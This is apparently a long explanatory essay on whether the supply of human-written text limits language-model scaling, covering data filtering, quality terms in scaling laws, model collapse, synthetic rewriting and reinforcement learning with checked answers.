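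The errors of image classifiers also fell faster than a power law. But most of the ten ranking methods that Sorscher and colleagues compared did poorly on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the best could discard only about 20 percent of the images without reducing accuracy. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that such methods cannot beat the power law when they keep 30 percent of the data or less, because most then do worse than random selection.

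Pruning would not solve a shortage of text even if it worked perfectly. The exponential curve relates error to the number of examples kept, and the collection they come from has to grow faster than that number. Pruning saves compute, but it adds no information to the collection. Sorscher and colleagues also found that it was best to keep the hard examples near the boundary when data was plentiful and the easy ones when it was scarce.

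Later work added a quality term to the scaling law itself. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, proposed:

L = E + A/N^α + B/(D^β·Q^γ)

Q is the quality of the data, from just above 0 to 1, and γ determines how strongly it affects the loss. To measure γ, the team took samples of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens from C4, a cleaned collection of web text, and damaged up to half of the documents in each sample by replacing half of their tokens with random ones. Q was the share of documents left intact. The fit gave β = 0.396 and γ = 0.401.

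Subramanyam and colleagues interpret a γ below 1 as evidence that models tolerate moderate damage well, but how much tolerance γ implies depends on β. Here both are about 0.4, so D^β·Q^γ is close to (D·Q)^0.4, and a dataset with half its documents damaged is worth about as much as a clean dataset with half as many tokens. The damaged documents therefore added almost nothing, though they did no harm either. In a translation task with milder damage, β was 0.250 and γ was 0.173, which implies that a damaged sentence pair kept about a quarter of its value.

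In this law, quality shifts the curve without changing its slope. The experiment used artificially damaged data and only one model size per task, so it does not show whether real filters behave the same way or whether larger models are less affected by the damage.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, made 23 versions of Common Crawl text by filtering it, removing duplicates or having a model rewrite it. They then trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. When they fitted the Chinchilla formula to each version, both the coefficients and the exponents changed. The curves often crossed, so the best dataset for a small training run might not be the best for a larger one. At the compute used for the largest Llama 3.1 model, the recommended number of tokens per parameter differed between versions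 by a factor of up to 182.

The exponents from these fits are in considerable doubt. B and β rose and fell almost together across the filtered versions (rank correlation 0.96). That can happen when a fit cannot separate the two, because increasing both can leave the curve nearly unchanged over a limited range. In one comparison, the fitted loss floors ran from 0.05 to 0.50, far below the 1.7 to 1.8 of the Chinchilla fits. The experiment's upper limits were 8 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and the largest Llama 3.1 model used about 4,000 times the compute that a run at both limits would use. The same caution applies to the team's estimate that removing exact duplicates, which left 83 percent of the text, made training 100 times more efficient.

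### When the best text comes first

A curve fitted to the best text may not hold once a developer has used up that text and turns to worse text. The size of the forecast error depends on how useful the worse text is for training.

Suppose a developer has 10 trillion tokens of good text and 90 trillion of poorer text. The developer fits the scaling law to small samples of the good text, measures loss on good text, and uses the published Chinchilla constants to forecast the effect of training on all 100 trillion tokens. The table shows how far the loss would fall if each poorer token were worth a fraction of a good one.

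| Worth of a poorer token | Equivalent good tokens | Data term | Share of the forecast improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as forecast) | 100 trillion | 0.049 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 55 trillion | 0.058 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 19 trillion | 0.079 | 35% |
| 0 | 10 trillion | 0.094 | 0% |

If poorer text is worth half as much as good text, the forecast is only slightly off, because loss depends only weakly on the amount of data. If it is worth a tenth as much, two-thirds of the expected improvement disappears. The small runs would not reveal this shortfall, since they contained no poor text.

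Fitting the law to random samples of the whole collection avoids this error but leaves another. Good sources are small, so a longer run repeats them more often, even if the proportions stay the same. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by mixing 117 million tokens of Wikipedia's best articles with ordinary web text. A large share of Wikipedia was best for predicting Wikipedia text in short runs, but it caused too much repetition in long runs, where the best mixture contained more web text.

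For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the mixture that worked best in a run one-sixteenth as long as the final one had a share of web text that was off by 85 percentage points. When the team also shrank the Wikipedia collection to a sixteenth of its size, so that the short run repeated it as often as the long run would, the error fell to 10 points. This correction made single-run forecasts worse for the smallest model, which had 30 million parameters, but improved them at all larger sizes.

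### Better data and better models since 2019

A September 2026 experiment estimated how much progress has come from better data. The experimenters took one published model recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained small models with combinations of the two. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The oldest collection was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages linked on Reddit, and the newest was UltraFineWeb, which used a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

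The experimenters looked for the best model size at each of several training budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. Losses on different datasets are not comparable, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ operations, the 2025 data improved compute efficiency 12.0-fold over the 2019 data, while the 2025 recipe improved it 3.7-fold over the 2019 recipe.

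Together, the newest data and recipe improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, which is less than the 44-fold that multiplying their separate gains of 12.0 and 3.7 would give. The gains were more independent when measured by benchmark scores, where adding a separate effect for data and for recipe explained 88 percent of the variation.

The experimenters warned that larger models might gain less from better data. Their largest compute budget was about 50 million times smaller than a frontier training run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A small model has limited capacity, so the quality of its data matters a great deal, while a large one may be able to absorb all the data and separate the useful from the useless. Many improvements in training recipes are also meant to keep very large runs stable, and small runs do not benefit from them.

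The results also depend on the tests. Models trained on The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and program code, did worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks favor ordinary English prose. Most of the newer collections are selected from the same source, Common Crawl. Better selection has made this finite stock of text more useful without enlarging it, and developers can improve the selection only so many times.

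### Training on the unfiltered web

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) tested whether large models need filters at all. They randomly sampled 670 million tokens from DataComp-LM's 240-trillion-token Common Crawl collection and made five filtered versions of the sample. The table shows how many tokens each filter would keep from the whole collection if it kept the same share as it did from the sample.

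| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Share of 240 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words such as "the" | 50.4% | 121 trillion |
| Repetition | Pages without many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 109 trillion |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 68 trillion |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass all of these and similar rules | 13% | 31 trillion |
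| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages without duplicates that a quality classifier also scores highly | 2.1% | 5 trillion |

The team trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, repeating the data for as long as the result improved. They measured the average loss on three collections of cleaner text: C4, a set of educational web pages, and a set of model-written textbooks and stories. For the smallest model, training on the unfiltered sample gave a higher loss than training on four of the five filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample gave a lower loss than all five after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from the largest model trained on the unfiltered sample.

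The small sample doesn't seem to explain why DCLM-Baseline lost this comparison. It had only about 14 million tokens, but it also lost when the team used 100 million, more than RefinedWeb had.

They then added text worse than anything a filter would normally let through. One kind was extra web pages with the words of each page in random order. The smallest models did worse with these pages. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million parameters did better with them than without them, except when the scrambled pages outnumbered the normal ones by eight to one. Even in that case, its loss was still falling when training stopped. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that they are related.

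The other kind consisted of random sequences of 10,000 invented words, which carry no information about language. They raised the loss of small models, but the damage shrank as models grew. A small amount of this text helped slightly, perhaps because it discouraged memorisation.

Mohri and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple mathematical model that learns several unrelated tasks. If the model has enough capacity, it can use separate components for each task, so the bad data do not interfere with the good, but if it has too little, the tasks compete. This fits the rare-skills theory of scaling laws, in which small models lack the capacity to learn rare skills.

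Text that looks normal but is wrong would be more harmful than junk. A model that often reads that the capital of France is Copenhagen would probably learn the wrong answer, however large it is. To see how common such text is, the team searched Common Crawl for pages related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had a language model judge them. On average, 2.0 to 5.9 pages per question supported the correct answer, depending on the subject, and fewer than 0.25 contradicted it. The collection predates 2023, so this is weak evidence about newer crawls with more machine-written text.

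### The 10³⁰ forecast

To extrapolate to the whole web, the team compared unfiltered text with filtered text from RefinedWeb, using samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. They recorded how long each model had to train on the unfiltered text to beat its best loss on the filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes, while an 80-million-parameter model could not beat its filtered-text loss with 10 billion tokens.

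Mohri and colleagues then extrapolated the trend twice, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the data. Both times, they predicted that the full 240 trillion tokens would beat the RefinedWeb selection at about 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the compute of a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and 20 times that of the run Epoch AI expects in 2028.

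The methods give about the same compute but very different model sizes and numbers of passes over the data. With 600 tokens per parameter, the model would have about 17 trillion parameters and train for 42 passes over the unfiltered web. With four passes, it would have about 170 trillion parameters. Either run would be far outside the range of the experiments, whose largest sample was 24,000 times smaller than the full collection.

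The training recipe may also have put the filtered text at a disadvantage. Mohri and colleagues tuned weight decay only between 0.1 and 0.5, well below the 3.2 that Kim and colleagues had used for their largest models. Stronger weight decay would probably help the filtered versions most, since they are repeated the most, and raise the compute at which the curves cross. Mohri and colleagues also tested only dense models, and they say that mixture-of-experts models might need more careful selection.

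### Where strict filters still win

Most experiments that favour strict filtering give the filtered data fewer passes or use smaller models. Models that learn to match pictures with captions show most clearly that the benefit of strict filtering depends on compute. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, trained such models on 128 million image–caption pairs and on the 10 percent whose captions best matched the images. When training processed 128 million pairs in total, counting repeats, average accuracy was 7.5 percentage points higher with the filtered subset. After about 450 million pairs, or 35 passes over the subset, the unfiltered data gave better results.

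To explain the reversal, the team ranked the data by quality and fitted a separate curve to each tenth. They modelled the error above its floor as proportional to n^b, where n is the number of pairs processed. The best tenth had b = −0.18 and the fourth-best had b = −0.10, so doubling the data removed about 12 percent of that error with the best tenth and 7 percent with the fourth-best. Better data did steepen the curve in this study, but repetition soon flattened it. After about four passes, another pass over the best tenth reduced error less than a first pass over the fourth-best.

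The best filter therefore became less strict as training grew. Keeping the top 10 percent was best up to 100 million pairs, the top 20 percent from there to 350 million, and the top 30 percent beyond that. These thresholds may not apply to text, because models of this kind compare every image with many captions. Goyal and colleagues also expected that the reversal might come later with a larger collection.

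The best quality cutoff also loosens with longer training for language models trained on a mix of scarce good text and ordinary web text. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ranked web documents with a quality classifier and compared mixtures built around the top 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent. The top 5 percent gave the lowest loss until about 5 billion training tokens, when the top 10 percent overtook it. After 30 billion tokens, the loss was 2.33 with the top 10 percent and 2.80 with the top 1 percent, which contained only 26 million tokens and was repeated so often that the loss rose.

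Mixing also makes strict selection workable for longer. In over 2,000 runs, Sedova and colleagues found that a model could use a scarce source 15 to 20 times when the rest of the mixture was new text, because the new text kept the model from overfitting. Larger models began overfitting sooner, but had reached a lower loss by then. The law they fitted to these runs gives repeated tokens a declining value, as the repetition formulas do, but counts the new text in full.

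German is a practical case because it has far less web text than English. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) selected German pages that were coherent, informative and educational, keeping about 5 percent of the documents, or 28 billion tokens. A 350-million-parameter model trained for 3.6 passes over these tokens averaged 39.2 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 34.4 percent for the same model trained for one pass over 100 billion randomly chosen tokens. The advantage remained after seven passes.

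Strict filtering does not always help, however. A model trained on another team's selection of 21 billion German tokens, repeated 4.8 times, scored 33.1 percent, worse than one trained on random text. Aynetdinov and colleagues attributed the low score to the weaker models used to judge the pages.

The German result is consistent with the results on unfiltered text. They can be compared by measuring compute in multiples of a single compute-optimal pass over the filtered text. At 20 tokens per parameter, one pass over U filtered tokens takes 6 × (U/20) × U, or 0.3U², operations.

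| Run | Filtered text | Compute in these units | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| German, 350 million parameters | 28 billion tokens | 0.9 | Filtered |
| Mohri, 1 billion parameters, 2-billion-token sample | 260 million | about 1,800 | Equal |
| Mohri, 1 billion parameters, 10-billion-token sample | 1.3 billion | about 1,200 | Equal |
| Forecast for the whole collection | 31 trillion | about 3,400 | Equal |
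| Run expected in 2028 | 31 trillion | about 170 | Probably filtered |

The German model never came close to running short of good text. At that level of compute, *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* found a similar pattern in English, where up to ten passes over strictly filtered text beat one pass over ten times as much unfiltered text. The advice to drop all filters applies only with more than 1,000 times the compute of one pass, and only to models large enough to tolerate low-quality text. Between those levels of compute, Goyal's and Sedova's results suggest loosening the filter gradually as compute increases.

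The choice of test accounts for some of the remaining disagreement. The German experiment used questions about school science, general knowledge and everyday situations, and educational pages help directly with many of these. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured loss, though they found roughly the same trends, with more noise, on three easy benchmarks. They also cite a finding that classifier-based filtering can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text.

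### The usable stock depends on compute

Because web text varies in quality, less of it is useful to small training runs than to large ones. A developer with little compute gains most from the 5 trillion tokens that a strict filter leaves, and those are usually enough for a small run. The larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro run used about 10²⁵ operations and processed 33 trillion tokens, roughly what the RefinedWeb rules would leave of the DataComp-LM collection.

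At 20 tokens per parameter, the run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations expected in 2028 would need about 408 trillion tokens. That is 13 passes over the 31 trillion tokens kept by the RefinedWeb rules, but only six over the 68 trillion kept by the English filter alone. A developer at that scale would have good reason to relax the rules. The shares of web text kept under both filters fall within the 10 to 40 percent that Epoch AI assumes is usable.

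Poorer text has some value, contrary to the scarcity argument, but it does not remove the limit. The full unfiltered web collection holds 7.7 times as many tokens as the RefinedWeb selection. If every extra token were as good as a filtered one, a developer who kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed could use about 60 times as much compute before needing more text. If the extra tokens were a tenth as useful, the developer could use only about three times as much.

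## Whether models can make their own training data

A developer who has run out of human text could have a model generate more training text. The objection in principle is that all of a model's information about the world came from its training data, so its output cannot add any.

Information theory makes this precise. Let W be the facts about the world, X the training data and Y the text that a model generates after training on X. If the model has no contact with W except through X, then:

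I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; X)

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By the data-processing inequality, text that a model generates from its training data alone can't have more mutual information with the world than that data has. This holds for models of any size. A model picks its words partly at random, but random choices carry no information about the world.

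The theorem is correct, but it assumes that nothing besides X enters the process. It also counts everything that a learner could work out from the data with unlimited computation. By that measure, a page with the rules of chess already contains the best move in every position, although nobody can read it off the page. New information or more usable structure can come from several places:

- **Source documents.** A model that rewrites a web page draws on the page as well as on its own parameters, and the result may be easier to learn from. *Will scaling work?* gives the example of a model that had learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A rewrite that states the relation in reverse adds no information about the world, but it fills that gap.
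- **Checkers.** A program that tests code or compares answers can reject wrong outputs, so the accepted ones are more accurate than the model's average.
- **Experiments and users.** Measurements and people's reactions to a model's answers are new observations of the world.
- **Compute.** A model can spend computation on deriving consequences, such as proofs. The Go program AlphaGo improved by playing against itself, because the rules determined who had won each game.

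A model that trains on its own unaided, unchecked writing uses none of these, and researchers have studied what happens to it in detail.

### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy when models train repeatedly on other models' output. It occurs even when the "model" is only a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, fitted to a few numbers:

1. Draw 10 numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.
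2. Calculate the mean and variance of those 10 numbers, and take the bell curve with these values as the new model.
3. Draw 10 numbers from the new model, discard the old ones and repeat.

A variance estimated from 10 numbers has some error, and the errors multiply from one generation to the next. If one estimate is 20 percent too high and the next is 20 percent too low, the variance ends up at 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 times its original value, so the errors don't cancel out. The table shows the typical (geometric mean) variance, which starts at 1.

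| Numbers per generation | After 1 generation | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The mean also drifts, and nothing corrects it, because each generation is fitted only to the previous one's output. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues proved in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance eventually shrinks to zero with any fixed sample size, though larger samples delay this.

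When models train on their own output, rare things disappear first. A word that appears on average once in 1,000 words is missing from 37 percent of 1,000-word samples. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its sample will never generate the missing word. This loss is especially harmful for scaling, because the rare-skills theory implies that large models improve mainly by learning ever rarer things.

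To test the effect on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned (further trained) OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated the next 64 tokens after every 64-token block, producing an artificial dataset of the same size for training the next generation. Training on the real articles had lowered the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 115 to 34. Later generations, trained without any of the original text, did worse by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, performance declined only slightly.

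Generating the text with beam search probably sped up the collapse, because beam search looks for the most likely continuation and so tends to discard unusual wording.

### Adding synthetic text instead of replacing human text

Developers do not normally throw away their old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained sequences of models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, loss rose with each generation. When the team added the new stories to all the earlier data, loss stayed level or fell. The growth of the dataset explained only part of this difference, because models still got worse, though more slowly, when an entirely synthetic dataset grew at the same rate.

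They explained the result with a sequence of linear regressions. Suppose that sampling noise adds one unit of squared error in the first generation.

| Data for generation i | Error added by generation i | Total after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| New synthetic data replace the old | 1 | 100 |
| New synthetic data replace the old, and the dataset is i times larger | 1/i | 5.2 |
| New synthetic data join all earlier data | at most 1/i² | at most 1.63 |

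In the last row, the new data make up only 1/i of the dataset, and the squared error depends on the square of that share. The total never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow.

With accumulation, the error still rose slowly in models that generate images of faces, and details such as glasses disappeared. The test on stories started from synthetic data, because TinyStories is machine-written.

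Synthetic data may not help even when the error is limited. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating synthetic data can leave the final model worse than one trained on the real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. Researchers disagree partly because they define "collapse" differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it for error that grows without limit, while others also use it for a lasting disadvantage compared with real data.

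### Rewriting when human text is plentiful

Most synthetic pretraining text now starts from human documents. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with freer generation by training over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters on topics taken from web pages. The table shows the results for models with 1 billion parameters.

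| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| All rewritten | No significant improvement |
| One-third rewritten | Reaches the same loss 5 to 10 times faster in long runs |
| Two-thirds rewritten | About as good as one-third |
| All textbooks | Much worse |
| Two-thirds textbooks | Worse |
| One-third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |

In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was about 30 percent. A rewriter with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion brought no further gain. Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rewritten text, although they tested only one round. Training on the textbooks did produce the pattern that collapse theories predict.

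These results do not show that rewriting extends a finite stock of text. The models had plenty of human text, so the experiment measured how much training time rewriting saved. That text was also unfiltered, so part of the benefit may have come from cleaning it up, which a filter can also do.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes the compute used for rewriting in its compute budget. Generating a rewritten token takes about four operations per parameter of the rewriter, two to read the source and two to write. The rewrites came from FinePhrase, a dataset of 486 billion synthetic tokens introduced in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026). The rewriter was SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 11 trillion tokens.

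The share of rewritten text that gave the lowest loss rose with compute, from under 10 percent at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations to a predicted 32 percent at 10²². To test the prediction, Roberts and colleagues trained models with 22 billion parameters on 0, 32, 50 and 100 percent rewritten text, using 33 times the compute of the largest run used to make the forecast. The 32 percent mixture had the lowest loss, within 1.1 percent of the predicted loss. Its loss averaged 0.983 bits per byte across 16 text collections, compared with 1.061 for human text alone.

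Much of that gain was distillation, the transfer of what one model has learned to another. SmolLM2 had trained on far more computer code than the human text in the experiment contained, and the loss on code fell from 1.106 to 0.694. The loss on C4, an ordinary web collection, hardly changed (0.827 to 0.828). The information transferred by distillation still comes from text that people wrote. Even so, the new model had a lower loss than the rewriter on 10 of the 16 collections, with about a tenth of SmolLM2's training compute.

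### Rewriting when human text is scarce

A developer who has run out of new human text needs to know whether rewriting the existing text is better than repeating it. Yu and Xiong (2026) tested this in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* by giving models a tenth of the text that the 20-token rule recommends. One group of models trained on that text repeatedly until they stopped improving. The other group also trained on versions of it that were rephrased or reformatted, for example as questions and answers.

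Yu and Xiong trained the rewriting models with rewards for writing well, staying faithful to the source and covering what the new model had not yet learned. Each time the new model stopped improving, they updated the rewriting models and generated more text. The process usually stopped helping after three rounds. The table shows how much new human text, used once, would have given the same average accuracy on nine tests.

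| Model | Human tokens | Repetition is worth | Rewriting is worth | Accuracy with repetition | With rewriting | With new text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million parameters | 0.8 billion | 6.6 billion | 34.1 billion | 46.8% | 50.3% | 51.2% |
| 1.1 billion | 2.2 billion | 15.5 billion | 57.4 billion | 51.7% | 55.8% | 55.6% |
| 2 billion | 4 billion | 21.8 billion | 73.9 billion | 54.5% | 58.6% | 57.8% |

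Rewriting the text made it 3.4 to 5.2 times as useful as repeating it did. The two larger models trained on rewritten text even did slightly better than models trained on the same number of tokens of new text.

The choice of tests favors rewriting, though. Most of the test questions are about science, general knowledge or everyday situations, and the rewriters turned web pages into similar questions. On HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, new text gave better results in every setting. The largest model scored 56.5 percent with new text, 53.9 with rewriting and 52.1 with repetition. The rewriters also started from an existing model, so they could have passed on facts from outside the small collection.

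The faithfulness reward limited this leakage. The model that provided this reward for reformatted texts rated 96 percent of them as faithful, compared with 35 percent when the rewriter had not been trained with the reward. The improvement was smaller in a separate check that compared the names in each text with those in its source, where 76 percent of the texts scored above 80 percent, compared with 62 percent without the training. Removing the reward reduced the smallest model's equivalent tokens from 34.1 billion to 13.8 billion, so inventing material was less useful than restating what the source contained.

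Roberts and colleagues ran a cleaner test by having models rewrite their own training data. They trained a rewriter for one pass on 5 billion tokens of educational web pages, then taught it to follow instructions using 1,000 sample rewrites by a stronger model. These samples totaled only about 7 million tokens, so they could add little outside knowledge. Finally, they trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original pages and the rewrites.

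At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best mixture of human and rewritten text gave a lower loss than any amount of training on the human text alone. Repeating only the human text began to raise the loss after about three passes. For the largest model, the best share of rewritten text rose from 13 percent to 71 percent as compute grew from the amount needed for three passes to the amount needed for 24. With the most compute, the model made nearly five passes over the human text and trained on about 58 billion rewritten tokens, almost 12 times as many as the human text contained.

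This is good evidence that compute can extract more from a fixed collection without a stronger teacher. The result is consistent with the data-processing inequality because ordinary training had left usable information in the text. But repetition did better than rewriting on question answering at small budgets, by 0.014 bits per byte, and rewriting helped less with another web collection. The compute budget also excluded training the rewriter.

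Roberts and colleagues described all their runs with one formula:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

R is the share of rewritten tokens, T is the amount of distinct human text, and F is a penalty for repeating that text. The floor, E(R), depends on the mixture because text that is entirely rewritten differs from the human text on which the team measures loss. D counts every rewritten token as new, even in the twelfth version of the same page, so the formula does not show when rewriting stops adding anything. Under the formula, the data term can keep shrinking, and only the floor and the repetition penalty limit how far the loss can fall.

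Other experiments have found limits. Roberts and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a 123-billion-parameter model generated mathematical text from web pages, and the benefit levelled off near 300 billion tokens. They also cite a 2026 forecast that paraphrasing would stop helping above 7 billion parameters. Their own 22-billion-parameter run counts against that forecast, but that run had plenty of human text and a rewriter with outside knowledge.

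If rewriting 100 trillion tokens made them worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as much as repeating them does, a developer who kept the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed could use about 12 to 27 times as much compute before running short of data again. Like the gain from ensembles, this gain would come only once. The estimate assumes that results from 5 billion human-written tokens or fewer apply to a collection at least 20,000 times larger.

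### Which developers disclose synthetic text

Few developers give exact proportions. An exception is the AI company IQuest Research, which described the data for its Loopie models in Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Loop the Loopies!*. The first stage of training made four passes over about 570 billion tokens of high-quality web text. The second used 1.26 trillion tokens, mostly from sources that are partly or wholly synthetic:

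| Kind of text | Share of the second stage |
|---|---|
| Synthetic science, code, encyclopaedia and textbook material | 21.9% |
| Web pages rewritten by a model | 17.6% |
| Exercises with solutions, both synthetic and curated | 27.8% |
| Code from people, with synthetic questions, dialogues and rewrites | 20.7% |
| Filtered web pages, including mathematics | 12.0% |

Kang and colleagues also cite Microsoft's Phi models, which used textbook-style synthetic data in pretraining up to Phi-4 in 2024, and Llama 4, for which Meta described a separate stage with synthetic reasoning data in 2025. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) write that the leading laboratories obviously use synthetic data widely, but they did not test whether it can enlarge a dataset without harming the model. The disclosures show that developers find synthetic text useful, but they do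 not show that it could replace the human text it is made from.

### Learning from checked attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses a checker where rewriting uses a source document. The model produces its own training examples by attempting problems, and a program determines which attempts succeeded. Gao and colleagues' recipe for Loopie is typical:

1. **Attempt.** The model generates a group of answers to the same problem.
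2. **Check.** For mathematics, a program compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs tests in an isolated environment.
3. **Update.** Training makes the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable, in proportion to how far each score is from the group's average.

Suppose two of eight attempts succeed, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Gao and colleagues discard such groups. A developer therefore needs problems that the model solves only sometimes, and must find harder ones as the model improves.

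A pass-or-fail check provides very little information, at most one bit per attempt and just 0.08 bits on average when only one attempt in 100 succeeds. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained models for 200 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 512 problems per step, or about 1.6 million attempts in total. All the checks together provided at most about 200 kilobytes of information, roughly the text of a short novel, from up to 27 billion generated tokens.

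This kind of training therefore uses a great deal of compute to produce a small amount of guidance. The guidance can still be valuable, since a few bits are enough to identify which of several methods works. The sceptic in Patel's debate objected in 2023 that searching through possible human thoughts would take far more compute than searching through moves in Go.

### How the gains grow with compute

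Pretraining loss follows a power law, but *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve described the success rate in reinforcement learning more reliably:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. If a model starts at 20 percent, its ceiling is 60 percent and B is 1, it reaches 40 percent at C_mid, 56 percent with ten times that compute and 59.6 percent with 100 times.

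Other researchers, including Meta's team for its Muse Spark model in 2026, report that multiplying compute by a given factor adds about the same number of points to the success rate each time. This trend is a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale. It can hold only over a limited range, because no success rate can exceed 100 percent, and it looks almost the same as the middle of an S-shaped curve.

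Cheng and colleagues fitted both formulas, a straight line and an S-shaped curve, to the first 200 steps of two runs, and both matched those results almost perfectly. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code began to level off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning.

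Doubling the compute is a very short extrapolation compared with pretraining, where developers forecast across several orders of magnitude. These measurements show that gains can be predictable within a run, but they do not establish a ceiling for the method, because better problems, a better starting model or a different recipe could change A. Loopie's developers switched to code when progress in mathematics stalled, and stopped training when test scores began to fall.

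### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

In 2025, researchers began to dispute whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it already has. Patel's sceptic had taken the second view in 2023. If that view is right, pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and a shortage of text would eventually hold back both.

The main evidence comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

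Suppose a base model (one before reinforcement learning) solves every problem 5 percent of the time. After training, it solves 60 percent of the problems 80 percent of the time and the rest never. On a single attempt, the trained model solves 48 percent of the problems, compared with 5 percent for the base model. But the trained model can never solve more than 60 percent, however many attempts it gets. The base model overtakes it at 18 attempts and solves over 99 percent of the problems with 100.

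Yue and colleagues found such crossings in real models in 2025. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that the base models overtook the trained ones somewhere between 8 and 400 attempts, depending on the test. Changing the training method hardly moved the crossing, and longer training moved it to fewer attempts. Nesov inferred that the base model's success rate at the crossing might be an upper limit even for much stronger training. Nesov also pointed to a study in which training on 1,000 worked examples made models about as good as those trained with reinforcement learning. So few examples could hardly have taught the models to reason from scratch.

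Other results from 2025 pointed the other way. Cheng and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found prolonged training can widen the range of problems a model solves. Wen and colleagues found that comparisons can change when researchers check the reasoning as well as the final answer, since a model given hundreds of attempts may sometimes reach the right answer through bad reasoning.

Cheng and colleagues' own experiments, published in October 2026, produced both outcomes. Reinforcement learning usually raised the success rate on one attempt and lowered it on 1,024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, a model with 14 billion parameters improved on both measures:

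| BoxNet | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in 1 attempt | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| Solved in 1,024 attempts | 34.0% | 51.0% |

The training had used mathematics problems, a different task from the one tested. Adding 5,000 coding problems reversed the result on a coding test, which suggests that the choice of problems also matters.

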